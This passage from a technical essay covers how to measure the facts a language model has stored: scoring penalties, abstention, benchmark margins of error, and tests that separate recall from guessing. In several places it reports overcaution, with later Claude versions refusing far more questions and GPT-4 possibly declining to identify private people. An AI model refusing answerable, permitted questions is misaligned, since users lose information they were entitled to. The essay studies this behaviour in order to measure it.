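Li argues against penalizing wrong answers when the aim is to estimate a model's size from what it has stored. Penalties of up to two points per wrong answer hardly changed how well scores tracked the sizes of open models ($R^2$ moved by at most 0.03), but they shifted the size estimates for individual models two- or threefold, depending on the developer. A penalty made the score depend more on how readily a model answers, which has little to do with its size. A score designed to discourage guessing can therefore be a poor measure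 of stored facts, though this doesn't refute Kalai and colleagues, who are concerned with what benchmarks encourage.

There is also some evidence that benchmarks don't determine how models behave. When GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini didn't answer correctly on the three hardest of Li's tiers, they gave a wrong answer rather than abstaining 98–99% of the time. The smaller GPT-5 models, mini and nano, did so only 3–4% of the time. The incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe is real, but OpenAI evidently managed to resist it by training GPT-5 mini and nano to abstain while most benchmarks still rewarded guessing.

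A penalty can only affect a model's choices during a test if the model is told about it. The AA-Omniscience prompt says that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer, but not how much better, so it doesn't settle whether a model should answer when it is 40% confident. Stating the penalty in the prompt would fix this. If evaluators also publish separate counts of right, wrong, partial and abstaining replies, readers can calculate any other score they prefer.

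### When cautious models seem to know less

Li's scores for Claude Opus, Anthropic's large model, rose until version 4.6 and then fell. With thinking turned off, Opus 4.6 answered 73.5% of the questions correctly, Opus 4.7 answered 67.6% and Opus 4.8 answered 61.9%. By Li's method for estimating size, the model would have shrunk from about 1.3 trillion parameters to 236 billion in two releases.

Li rejects the idea that the later versions scored lower because they had stored fewer facts. The later versions refused to answer far more often, and Li's score gives no points for a refusal, so a more cautious model scores lower even if it has stored the same facts. With a mild penalty for wrong answers, the older versions lose points for their wrong guesses and the ranking largely reverses.

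An earlier pair of models shows the same pattern more strongly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On the fifth tier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of the questions and Sonnet 4 refused 85%.

More refusals probably caused these drops, but Li concedes that nobody has shown the later models still store the missing facts. Li also found that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 never gave the same wrong answer on the 15 obscure questions that both got wrong. Versions built on the same underlying model often share such errors, so Opus 4.7 may come from a separate training run and could have stored somewhat different facts, though 15 questions are too few to settle this.

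A cautious model's accuracy is therefore best read as a lower limit on what it has stored. Two models can be compared by accuracy alone only if they abstain about equally often.

### Results in late 2026

Scores on AA-Omniscience have risen sharply. In the first results, from November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with an index of 4.8, and only two other models scored above zero. About a year later, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The new version is slightly harder, so easier questions can't explain the rise.

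The leader on the index isn't the model that gets the most questions right. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. The missing figures for each model follow from the way the scores fit together:

$$\text{index} = \text{accuracy} - \text{hallucination rate}\times(100\% - \text{accuracy})$$

Fable 5.1 scored 46 with an accuracy of 68%, so it must have answered about 22% of all questions incorrectly, which is about 69% of those it didn't get right. Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%, so it must have answered about 59% of the questions correctly and only about 5% incorrectly. Fable 5.1 has probably stored more of these facts, although some of its extra right answers may be lucky guesses, and Carbon may have declined some questions it could have answered correctly. The models resemble A and B in the example, but guessing can explain much less of the difference in accuracy if the answers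 are as hard to guess as they look.

Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. It isn't among the top three on the index, so its accuracy can't be much above 48%. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded a rate of 1% for MiniCPM5-1B. A model with about a billion parameters can't have stored many specialist facts, so it presumably abstained on nearly every question.

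### How many questions

The current AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions, and models answer each one once. For a score that is a simple share *p* of *n* questions, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Fable 5.1's accuracy of 68% has a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. For a score near 50%, a margin of 5 points requires about 400 questions, and a margin of 2 points requires about 2,400.

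Right minus wrong varies more, because one question can move the total by two points. If *r* is the share of right answers and *w* the share of wrong ones, the margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{r+w-(r-w)^2}{n}}$$

or about 2 points for Carbon and 3 for Fable 5.1. Carbon's lead of six points over Opus 5.5 is therefore probably real, but the two points between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 could easily be chance.

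With only 100 questions, the three models in the example would be hard to tell apart on some scores. B's net score is 45, give or take about 12 points, and C's is 38, give or take about 10, so the evaluator couldn't say which was better. The wrong shares are even less certain, because they are based on only 5 wrong answers for B and 2 for C. The simple formula is unreliable for shares this close to zero. The Wilson interval works better and gives 4–21% for B and 1–11% for C.

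Splitting a test by topic leaves fewer questions behind each score. The original AA-Omniscience had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and its developers published a tenth of them, or about 14 per topic. With that few questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 26 points. Jackson and colleagues reasonably warn against using the public set to compare topics.

Asking the same questions again doesn't reduce this margin of error, which exists because a different set of questions would have given a different score. Repeated runs reduce only the variation in a model's replies. If an evaluator asks 100 questions ten times each and the model answers each question the same way every time, treating the replies as 1,000 separate results would shrink the margin from about 10 points to 3 without adding any information.

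When two models answer the same questions, it is better to compare them question by question. Suppose one gets 520 of 1,000 right and the other gets 500. If we treat these results as separate samples, the 2-point difference has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, so it could be chance. But suppose both models got the same 480 questions right, only the first got another 40 right, and only the second got another 20 right. Only those 60 questions distinguish the models, and the margin of error falls to about 1.5 points, which is small enough to conclude that the first model does slightly better.

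## Checking whether a right answer was recalled

Suppose a model correctly says that Eliot, Maine, was incorporated in 1810. The guess rate shows roughly how many right answers in a whole test are lucky, but not whether this one is. To find out, the evaluator can run further checks after the test. The easier checks change the question and work with any model, while the harder ones require the model's training text or a second model trained without the fact.

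| Check, from cheapest to costliest | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the subject, or swap in another | An answer that comes from the wording alone | A clue in the subject's name |
| Put an invented subject in the same sentence | A guess from the wording or the style of the name | A guess from partial knowledge of the real subject |
| Repeat the question in paraphrase | An arbitrary guess that changes with the wording | A guess that the model makes every time |
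| Search the training text | Recall of a plain statement of the fact, if a thorough search finds none | Facts in unexpected wording, or only implied |
| Compare models trained with and without the fact | Sources other than the removed text, if only the model trained with it succeeds | Whether the removal was complete |

### Changing the question

In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have stored Lindgren's birthplace, it may have inferred the country from her Swedish-sounding name, or it might answer "Sweden" for anybody.

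Removing the subject from a question tests whether the remaining wording is enough to produce the answer. Saynova and colleagues replace the subject with "He", "She" or "It" and check whether the answer stays the same. For the question about Eliot, the evaluator could ask when "the town in York County, Maine" was incorporated. If the model still answers 1810, it may not have needed the town's name.

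The evaluator can estimate how often the model guesses a particular answer by asking the same question about other real subjects. Suppose the evaluator asks about other towns in Maine and collects 50 that the model gets wrong. If the model answered 1810 for only one of them, it seldom guesses that year, but if it answered 1810 for 15, it guesses that year often. This rate can replace *g* in the earlier formula for the share of right answers that come from recall. For a model that has stored a tenth of these years, a rate of 1 in 50 gives an 85% chance that it recalled Eliot's year, and a rate of 15 in 50 gives 27%.

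An invented person is a useful test subject when the style of a name may suggest the answer. Saynova and colleagues took names from an online generator and checked that none matched an entry in Wikidata. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, gave Japan as the citizenship of the nonexistent Hirashima Hideyoshi, so the same answer for a real person with a similar name is weak evidence of recall. The invented name shouldn't resemble a famous one. The model gave philosophy as the field of "Nina Schopenhauer", presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer. Chat models often decline to answer questions about invented people, so the evaluator may have to ask for a best guess.

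Paraphrasing a question doesn't expose a guess that the model makes every time, and there are many such guesses. Saynova and colleagues collected 1,868 made-up facts about nonexistent people, towns, bands and other things. For each one, GPT-2 XL kept the same answer among its top three in at least five wordings.

### Combining the checks in PrISM

Saynova and colleagues built these checks into PrISM, a method that uses three criteria to collect examples of the different ways a model reaches an answer.

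1. *Fact completion.* The prompt gives a subject and a relation, and the model continues with the right kind of thing, such as a place after "was born in".
2. *Confident prediction.* The answer is among the model's top three for at least five wordings. An answer that appears for only one wording counts as unconfident.
3. *No dependence on heuristics.* The model has probably memorised the fact, and no surface clue points to the answer.

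For the third criterion, PrISM estimates memorisation from popularity, using a cut-off of 1,000 on a score based on 2019 Wikipedia page views. It also applies string-match and person-name filters like those of Poerner and colleagues, and the pronoun test for prompt bias. Together the criteria separate four kinds of prediction.

| Kind of prediction | Fact completion | Confident | Free of heuristics | Example from GPT-2 XL |
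|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | No | | | "Nara also enjoyed success in": "the" |
| Guesswork | Yes | No | | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in": "Russia" (it was Berlin) |
| Heuristics recall | Yes | Yes | No | "Balo Windhair has a citizenship of": "Canada" (he doesn't exist) |
| Exact fact recall | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of": "Singapore" |

PrISM's tests are strict because they are meant to select clean examples rather than classify every answer. To count as exact recall, an answer must also be correct, and only 191 facts qualified for GPT-2 XL. An evaluator can use these tests, but an answer that fails one may still have been recalled.

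Saynova and colleagues also used the tests to re-examine 1,209 items from CounterFact, a dataset that Kevin Meng and others published in 2022. GPT-2 XL completes all of them correctly, and earlier researchers had treated them as recalled facts. The model may have relied on heuristics in 510 items, where the clue was the wording in 335 cases, a person's name in 155 and both in 20. In 365 items, the subject is so obscure that the model is unlikely to have memorised the fact. About 172 items are in both groups, so the two groups cover roughly 703 items, or 58%. Another 478 (40%) passed both tests, and the remaining 28 have no popularity score.

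These counts could be too high or too low. The name filter is broader than Poerner and colleagues' version because it flags an answer anywhere in the model's top ten instead of the top three. It flagged most of the people it could test, though GPT-2 XL had surely stored some of those facts. But CounterFact has only one wording per item, so Saynova and colleagues couldn't test for confidence, and some of the 478 may be guesses. Eight items also contain a "not" that reverses their meaning. For example, "French" counted as a correct completion of "The language used by Louis Bonaparte is not the language of the".

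The mixture matters because researchers had used CounterFact to find where models store facts. Their method, *causal tracing*, adds noise to a model's representation of the subject, which makes the original answer less likely. It then restores one internal state at a time to see which make the answer likely again. Kevin Meng and others had found that the states with the largest effect were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Saynova and colleagues found this pattern clearly only in exact recall. In guesswork and generic language modelling, late layers at the end of the prompt mattered most, and in heuristics recall no position stood out.

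Yet a mixture of exact recall, heuristics and guesswork in roughly equal parts produced the middle-layer pattern again. An average over right answers can therefore look like recall even when most of them were not recalled exactly. The tracing results come from GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and are now mainly of historical interest because current models may work differently.

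### Searching the training text

If a model's training text is public, the evaluator can search it for the fact. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) did this in *NanoKnow* for nanochat, a family of small models trained on 97 million web documents. For each question, they retrieved the 100 best-matching documents and kept those that contained the answer. They then used another language model to check whether the surrounding text actually answered the question.

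In Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the words of the right answer appeared in a document for 73.9% of the questions, but after the context was checked, only 66.2% had a document that answered them. For example, the official answer to whom Justin Bieber's song "Love Yourself" is about is Rihanna, and her name appeared in a passage about Icelandic musicians.

A nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters correctly answered about 20% of the questions that had a supporting document and 0.8% of those that had none. By these figures, about 98% of its right answers had support in the training text. The model therefore probably recalled most of them, though a model can also guess a fact that its training text includes. Finding a supporting document doesn't show that the model stored the fact, since it failed on about four-fifths of the supported questions.

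The contrast is much weaker when the model can choose from a list. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave four-option questions to three sizes of OLMo 2, a model family whose training text is public. The models got 70–83% right on questions drawn from that text and 33–44% right on questions about events after their release. Ye and colleagues had kept only recent questions that all three models failed in all 11 free-form answers, so the models had almost certainly not stored the facts. They still beat the 25% expected from random choice.

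Ye and colleagues also found that the models were right 54–68% of the time about subjects that appear only once in the training text, which they compare with a guess rate of 25%. The recent questions suggest that the smallest model's guess rate is nearer 33%. If the two sets of questions are equally easy to guess, the earlier correction for guessing gives that model a stored share of about 30% instead of 38%.

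A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that matching strings can miss facts that the text paraphrases or only implies. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that compares an OLMo model's reply with the model's full training text in about 4.5 seconds, but it finds only word-for-word matches. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a search through about nine terabytes of OLMo 2's training data for overlaps of at least 40 words. That minimum suits a search for copied documents, but it is too long for a fact such as a town's year of incorporation, which takes up only a few words. A search for "Eliot" and "1810" would also miss a news story that mentions only the town's bicentennial in 2010.

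### Training with and without the fact

The most direct test is to train the same model twice, leaving out the text that states the fact the second time, as Kandpal and colleagues did for quiz questions. If only the first model answers correctly, it probably learned the fact from the removed text. Chance differences between training runs can also make the two models answer a single question differently. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* reduces these differences in the later stages of training by giving both models the same data in the same order, with the same random seeds.

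Few evaluators can afford to train a model even once. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) lowers the cost by combining several experiments in one training run of a model with about a billion parameters. Only the developer of a closed model can run such experiments on it.

Removing a passage completely from training text is also surprisingly hard. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, collected 50-token passages whose second half a model could complete word for word from the first. They deleted every exact copy from the training text and trained a new model from scratch, which could still complete about 40% of the passages. Some of these had near-duplicates or shorter fragments left in the text, and others followed predictable patterns such as counting. When the researchers deleted partial matches as well,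 the figure fell to about 1%. A fact can appear in many more forms than a fixed passage, so facts are probably even harder to remove.

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, went further and deleted every sentence that named the subject. They tested whether a model that had learned facts in English could give them in Persian without training on them in Persian. They continued training a small English model on different versions of a Persian web corpus, then tested 500 facts, with five possible answers for each. The wrong answers were either close to the right one, such as neighbouring capitals, or random answers to the same kind of question.

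| Persian training text | Right in Persian, close options | Right in Persian, random options |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 31.4% |
| Complete | 46.6% | 61.6% |
| Without sentences naming both subject and answer | 40.0% | 54.2% |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 32.4% | 42.4% |
| Without a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2% | 61.4% |

Removing unrelated text made almost no difference, so the missing facts must have caused the lower scores. Deleting only the sentences that named both subject and answer was not enough. Oji and colleagues suggest that the model still learned the link from documents that named the two in separate sentences.

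The English-only model scored 26.0% on the close options and 31.4% on the random ones in Persian, a language it had never been trained on. Guessing would give 20%. A model trained only on Persian did better in English, scoring 32.8% and 40.0%. The cause isn't clear. Some options may be more probable as text, regardless of the question, and web text in one language usually contains some text in other languages.

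This floor is a better estimate of the guess rate than 20%. With a guess rate of 20%, the model trained without the subjects is estimated to have had about 16% of the facts available in Persian, but with a guess rate of 26%, the estimate falls to about 9%. Oji and colleagues use the measured scores as their baseline, but they assume 20% in their appendix's causal argument, which their own results show is too low.

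The remaining 6.4 points are also uncertain, with a margin of error of about 5.6 points if we treat the two results as separate samples. There is somewhat better evidence that a few facts carried over. In Persian, the model trained without the subjects correctly gave 39.9% of the facts it knew in English and 24.4% of those it didn't, while the English-only model showed almost no gap. All these models have 572 million parameters, so the floor may be different for larger ones, and it needs to be measured separately for each test with fixed options.

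### Facts that no document states

Even a perfect search of the training data could not rule out recall, because a model can work out a fact during training that no document states. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, gave GPT-3.5 further training on the distances between known cities and places with labels such as "City 50337". All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away from the labelled places. Together, the distances implied that City 50337 was Paris, but no training example named it. When the researchers asked for the names of five such places, without allowing written reasoning, the models were right 56% of the time on average.

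To rule out guessing, Treutlein and colleagues used a version of the subject swap, asking the model the same question about other labels and measuring how often it gave the same answer. Testing the model before its extra training would have been simpler, but that earlier model often refused to answer, which would have made the guess rate look too low.

An ordinary GPT-3.5 failed to identify the cities when given up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt. This suggests that the trained models had worked out the cities during training, not when asked. The evidence is only indirect, because the trained models had seen about 5,000 examples for each city.

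Other facts can be spread across training examples in the same way. In another experiment, the training examples gave only the results of coin flips. In 22 of 24 cases, the researchers could tell from the probabilities a model later gave whether its coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reviews related work, including evidence that models can describe behaviour they were trained to show. So even if the training text never states a fact, that doesn't prove the model hasn't learned it.

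An evaluator also cannot assume that a model has derived everything its training text implies. Treutlein and colleagues used special datasets and found that models did this unreliably, and the models that Karmim and colleagues trained often failed to combine even two facts they had stored. The problem is also smaller for well-chosen recall-only questions, since few other facts imply a minor actor's exact date of birth.

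Whether a derived fact counts as stored depends on the definition. Ye and colleagues classify answers by the training text, so they count a right answer that the text doesn't contain as generalisation, not memorisation. By that standard, the model has not stored the identity of City 50337. Under the definition used here, the model has stored the identity if it worked this out during training and kept the result. If it combines the distances each time someone asks, its answer is an inference. The answer alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

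When mapping a model's knowledge boundary, whether the model can supply a fact matters more than where the fact came from, so City 50337 belongs inside the boundary. Someone checking whether a book was in the training text needs the stricter definition, because a fact the model derived is not evidence of copying. A developer who has removed every document that states a dangerous fact still has to test whether the model can produce it.

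## What wrong answers and abstentions leave undecided

A right answer to a well-made recall-only question is good evidence that a model has stored the fact, but a wrong answer or an abstention is much weaker evidence that it hasn't. In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2, an open model from 2023, two prompts about the seventeenth-century mathematician Isaac Barrow. The model correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of", but it completed "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is" with "not clear from the provided biographical information". An evaluator who tried only the second prompt would have concluded that the model didn't know Barrow's field.

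The researchers collected facts that the model got right with one wording and wrong with another, then sorted about 200 of the failures by hand. Roughly half named the wrong thing, a fifth expressed uncertainty and the rest were irrelevant. Some of the right answers may have been lucky guesses, but the results still suggest that a model can answer wrongly or abstain even when it has stored the fact.

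A model may answer a question wrongly because of its wording, even if it has stored the answer. Using fill-in-the-blank tests, Jiang and colleagues found in 2019 that BERT's top answer to "DirectX is developed by" was Intel, but that it correctly chose Microsoft after "DirectX is created by". They concluded that any one wording gives only a lower bound on what a model knows. Cao and colleagues later showed that better wordings can also help a model guess.

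### Ten questions about each fact

Calderon and colleagues built the WikiProfile benchmark to separate facts a model lacks from facts it has stored but can't retrieve. It has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of the band Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money.

| Questions | What they test | Example |
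|---|---|---|
| Two with the original passage | Encoding | The model continues the band's Wikipedia article from "along with bassist", or answers a question placed after the passage |
| Two direct questions | Knowing | Which bassist formed Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again? |
| Two reverse questions | Knowing | Which band did Bobby Paterson form with three former members of Friends Again? |
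| Four multiple-choice questions | Recognition | The direct and reverse questions again, with four options each |

Each model answers every question eight times. The grade for a question *q* is

$$g(q)=\frac{\text{right answers}}{\text{right answers}+\text{wrong answers}}$$

which leaves out abstentions and partly correct answers. A model passes a question if its grade is above one half. It *encodes* a fact if it passes at least one of the two questions that come with the passage, and it *knows* a fact if it passes all four direct and reverse questions. Encoding is a test of storage based only on replies, so it works for closed models too.

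These results, with and without thinking, combine into five profiles. The table shows how often each occurred in two leading models from late 2025 and in a smaller open model.

| Profile | Encoded | Known | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
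| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

GPT-5 encoded 95% of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro 98%. But without thinking, GPT-5 failed to recall about a third of all the facts despite having encoded them, and Gemini 3 Pro about a quarter. Calderon and colleagues conclude that leading models now fail mostly because they can't recall what they have stored, at least for facts in Wikipedia.

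They also argue that larger models store more facts but aren't necessarily better at recalling them. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% of the facts in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. But a model that encodes more facts has more facts it can fail to recall. Among the facts each model encoded, the share it recalled directly rose from 6% in the smallest model to 24%, 37% and 47% in successively larger ones, so in this family at least, larger models were better at both encoding and recall.

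### Does the passage give the answer away?

The encoding test uses passages with a median length of 100 words, and these may help a model infer the answer. The passage about Love and Money gives the band's city, founding year and musical style, and names its other members. A model that knows a lot about Glasgow's music scene might infer Paterson's name from those clues without having stored who founded the band.

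Calderon and colleagues kept the answer out of the passage, looked for answers that would be hard to guess, and switched thinking off. Leading models still encoded nearly all the facts when the pass mark rose from 50% to 99%. A second grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with the first on 98.2% of a sample of replies. The researchers also reviewed 237 facts with at least one question that none of the strongest models answered correctly, and removed 43 of those facts as faulty.

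The paper did not measure how often a model that hadn't stored a fact would still complete its passage correctly. The smallest Gemma 3 model passed the encoding test on only 14% of the facts, so most answers are hard for a weak model to guess. GPT-5 could presumably guess many more. But if it had stored only the 62% of facts that it knew without thinking, it would have to guess 88% of the others correctly to reach an encoding rate of 95%. That seems very unlikely for answers chosen to be hard to guess.

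Passages about events after a model's training cutoff would provide the missing guess rate. WikiProfile already has a question about the loan of a fossil in December 2024, which would work for models whose training text ended before then.

The experiment by Liu and colleagues is somewhat reassuring because their model could complete hardly any passages once they had removed even partial matches from its training text. However, a completion had to match 25 tokens exactly, and a bassist's name is much shorter and easier to guess.

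Guessing from the passage could also affect the comparison between popular and obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most-viewed pages and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed. Calderon and colleagues infer that models usually store rare facts but have trouble recalling them. But if passages about obscure subjects let the model guess some answers, the true gap in storage is wider than five points.

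The gap in encoding also looks small partly because both rates are close to 100%. Failures to encode were 11 times as common for the obscure pages, while failures to recall were 2.4 times as common. The first ratio is very uncertain, since 0.5% of 430 facts is about two facts. Recall failures still affected many more facts, so the conclusion is reasonable for the model's total errors, but it doesn't follow that popularity has little effect on storage.

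### One success against four

The two definitions would produce a gap even if the passage made no difference. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each question, with or without the passage, and the results are independent. Then it encodes and knows these shares of the facts:

$$1-(1-0.9)^2=99\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9^4\approx 66\%$$

This is close to the pattern for GPT-5, although the imaginary model does equally well on all six questions. A real model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass another, which makes the effect smaller.

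Calderon and colleagues chose the definitions deliberately, because a single success can show that a fact is stored, while reliable knowledge shouldn't depend on how someone asks. Both definitions are sensible, but the difference between the two percentages can't be read as the share of facts lost in recall.

The published results allow a partial correction, which is to count only the direct questions. These ask for the same answer as the passage does, so they make the fairer comparison. Of the facts GPT-5 encoded, it passed both direct questions for 82.9%, both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for only about 65%. Counting only the direct questions lowers its failure rate from about 35% to about 17%, so roughly half of the apparent recall problem comes from also requiring the reverse questions.

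Even the 17% includes some effect of the definitions, because it compares success on either of two questions with success on both of two others. The researchers found no significant difference between their two styles of wording, but they compared overall scores, which can be the same even if the model gets different facts right with each wording. A cleaner comparison would use the same question with and without the passage.

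GPT-5 had very probably stored many of the facts it failed to give, but the one-third figure is specific to this set of questions and this definition of knowing.

### Facts that work in one direction

Reverse questions are hard because a model trained on a fact stated in one order can fail when a question reverses that order. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with invented facts in *The Reversal Curse*. They trained GPT-3 further on sentences such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each set had 30 facts, with 30 paraphrases of each. The model was right 96.7% of the time when a question gave the description and asked for the name, which matched the order in training, but only 0.1% of the time when it gave the name and asked for the description.

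With a training set that put the names first, accuracy was 50% on questions in the same order and zero on reversed questions. On the reversed questions, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the set. Yet models could easily reverse a fact in the prompt.

Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named 79% of the parents, including Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When asked for the famous child of each parent it had identified, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success.

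Some of those failures may have been excessive caution, because GPT-4 may have been trained to avoid revealing information about private people. But Llama 1 models with no training as assistants also did much better at naming parents than children, probably because people write "Tom Cruise's mother" far more often than "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son".

The reversal curse depends on how a model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by also training models on text with the word order reversed. GPT-5 had a gap of only about nine points between direct and reverse questions, but it was tested on different questions from GPT-4.

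Calderon and colleagues found that reverse questions in multiple-choice form were no harder than direct ones, and were easier for nine of their 13 models. They argue from this that models do store the link in both directions. But a model that sees the names of four bands can check who founded each one, which requires the fact only in its usual direction. The results show that a model can use the fact to answer a reverse question, but not that it has stored a reverse link.

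If a model can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, whether it lacks a fact depends partly on what counts as one fact. If "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise" are the same fact, GPT-4 had stored it. An evaluator testing whether a model has stored a fact should ask about it in the direction people usually write it, and report results for reverse questions separately.

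### What thinking recovers

For the models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they encoded but didn't know directly, and fewer than 20% of those they hadn't encoded. It helped most where recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20 points for the obscure pages and 11 for the popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which reduced the gap between them to about two points.

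Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that thinking mainly helps models recall what they have stored. They acknowledge another possibility, that a model which hasn't stored a fact often also lacks the related facts needed to infer it. The models trained to think also became more consistent, so the gains can't all come from trying a wider range of answers. Gemma 3 models, which were only instructed to reason step by step, became less consistent.

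In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied how thinking helps by comparing Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a set built from Wikidata. They drew up to 100 answers to each question and measured the share of questions with at least one right answer. Thinking raised this share for every model on both sets, and nearly doubled it for Qwen on SimpleQA Verified. Questions labelled as needing reasoning or several steps didn't benefit more than simple ones.

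Some of the gain came from extra computation alone. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on a single attempt was 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, compared with 20.6% without thinking, and 55.4% on EntityQuestions, compared with 45.7%. On SimpleQA Verified, the gains shrank once the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

Related facts also helped. The researchers listed the facts the model had mentioned while thinking, deleted any statement that gave the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with thinking turned off. The model did considerably better with these facts than with filler of similar length. In one example, it could name the tenth king of Nepal only after seeing a list of the first nine.

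This example shows how hard it is to separate recall from inference. With only filler, the model named the seventh king. The list may have helped the model recall the tenth, but it also ruled out nine wrong answers.

Factual errors that a model makes while thinking can also lead it to a wrong answer. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of final answers were right when every fact the model mentioned while thinking was correct, but only 26.4% were right when at least one was wrong. Question difficulty explains some of this difference, because harder questions produce more errors in both the thinking and the final answer. A smaller difference remained when comparing answers to the same question.

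A model may fail to recall some of what it has stored even with thinking on. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models don't recall stored knowledge as well as they could by default, and that further training can improve this. An evaluator should therefore test with thinking both on and off, and list separately the facts that appear only when it is on, since the model may have inferred some of them.

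### Answers that never appear

A model may have stored a fact that it won't produce in any practical number of attempts. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inside-Out* with Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They asked each model roughly 1,700 questions about people's spouses, products' makers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. They drew 1,000 answers to each question, had another model mark them, and added the official answer if it wasn't among the 1,000.

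They defined knowledge by how well a method ranks these answers:

$$K=\frac{\text{pairs with the right answer ranked above the wrong one}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}$$

External methods use only the model's output probabilities, such as how likely it is to write an answer or to call that answer true. The internal method was a simple classifier that the researchers trained to recognise right answers from the model's internal state. They called any advantage of the internal method over the external ones "hidden knowledge".

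For example, one question for Gemma was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012. It never wrote the official answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts. Ranking the answers by how likely Gemma was to write them put 3 of 8 pairs in the right order, but the classifier ordered all 8 correctly.

Across the three models, the classifier scored on average 40% higher than the best external method, with an advantage of 14% for Llama and 57% for Gemma. On average, all 1,000 answers were wrong for 56% of the questions. For 9% of the questions, the model never gave a right answer, yet the classifier ranked the official answer above every wrong one.

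That last result needs some caution, because the researchers supplied the right answer and the classifier only had to pick it out. A random ranking of the right answer and *n* different wrong ones puts the right one first with probability 1/(*n* + 1), which is about 9% for ten wrong answers and less than 1% for hundreds. A human-written answer might also stand out from a set of odd guesses. The study still makes it risky to treat 1,000 failures as proof that a fact is missing from a model, although the models it tested are small and several years old.

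### What repeated sampling can settle

Asking a question many times still helps, because it catches slips and finds facts that a model recalls only occasionally. In the *Inside-Out* experiment, always choosing the most probable next token gave a right answer for 21% of the questions, while at least one of the 1,000 sampled answers was right for 44%.

The second figure includes lucky guesses, which become more likely with more attempts, so it isn't the share of facts the models had stored. A model that picks birthdays at random has a 24% chance of being right at least once in 100 attempts, and a $1-(364/365)^{1000}\approx 94\%$ chance in 1,000. The "at least one right answer in 100" measure in *Thinking to Recall* has the same weakness, especially when the answer is a year.

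Swapping in other subjects helps here too. If a model gives 3 October as one person's birthday 40 times in 1,000, but gives that date about 3 times in 1,000 when asked about other people, it has probably stored something about that person's birthday.

The same problem arises when an evaluator varies the conditions instead of repeating the question. Kim and colleagues call knowledge "behaviorally accessible" if the model answers correctly under at least one of the conditions they tested, so each added condition is another chance for a lucky guess.

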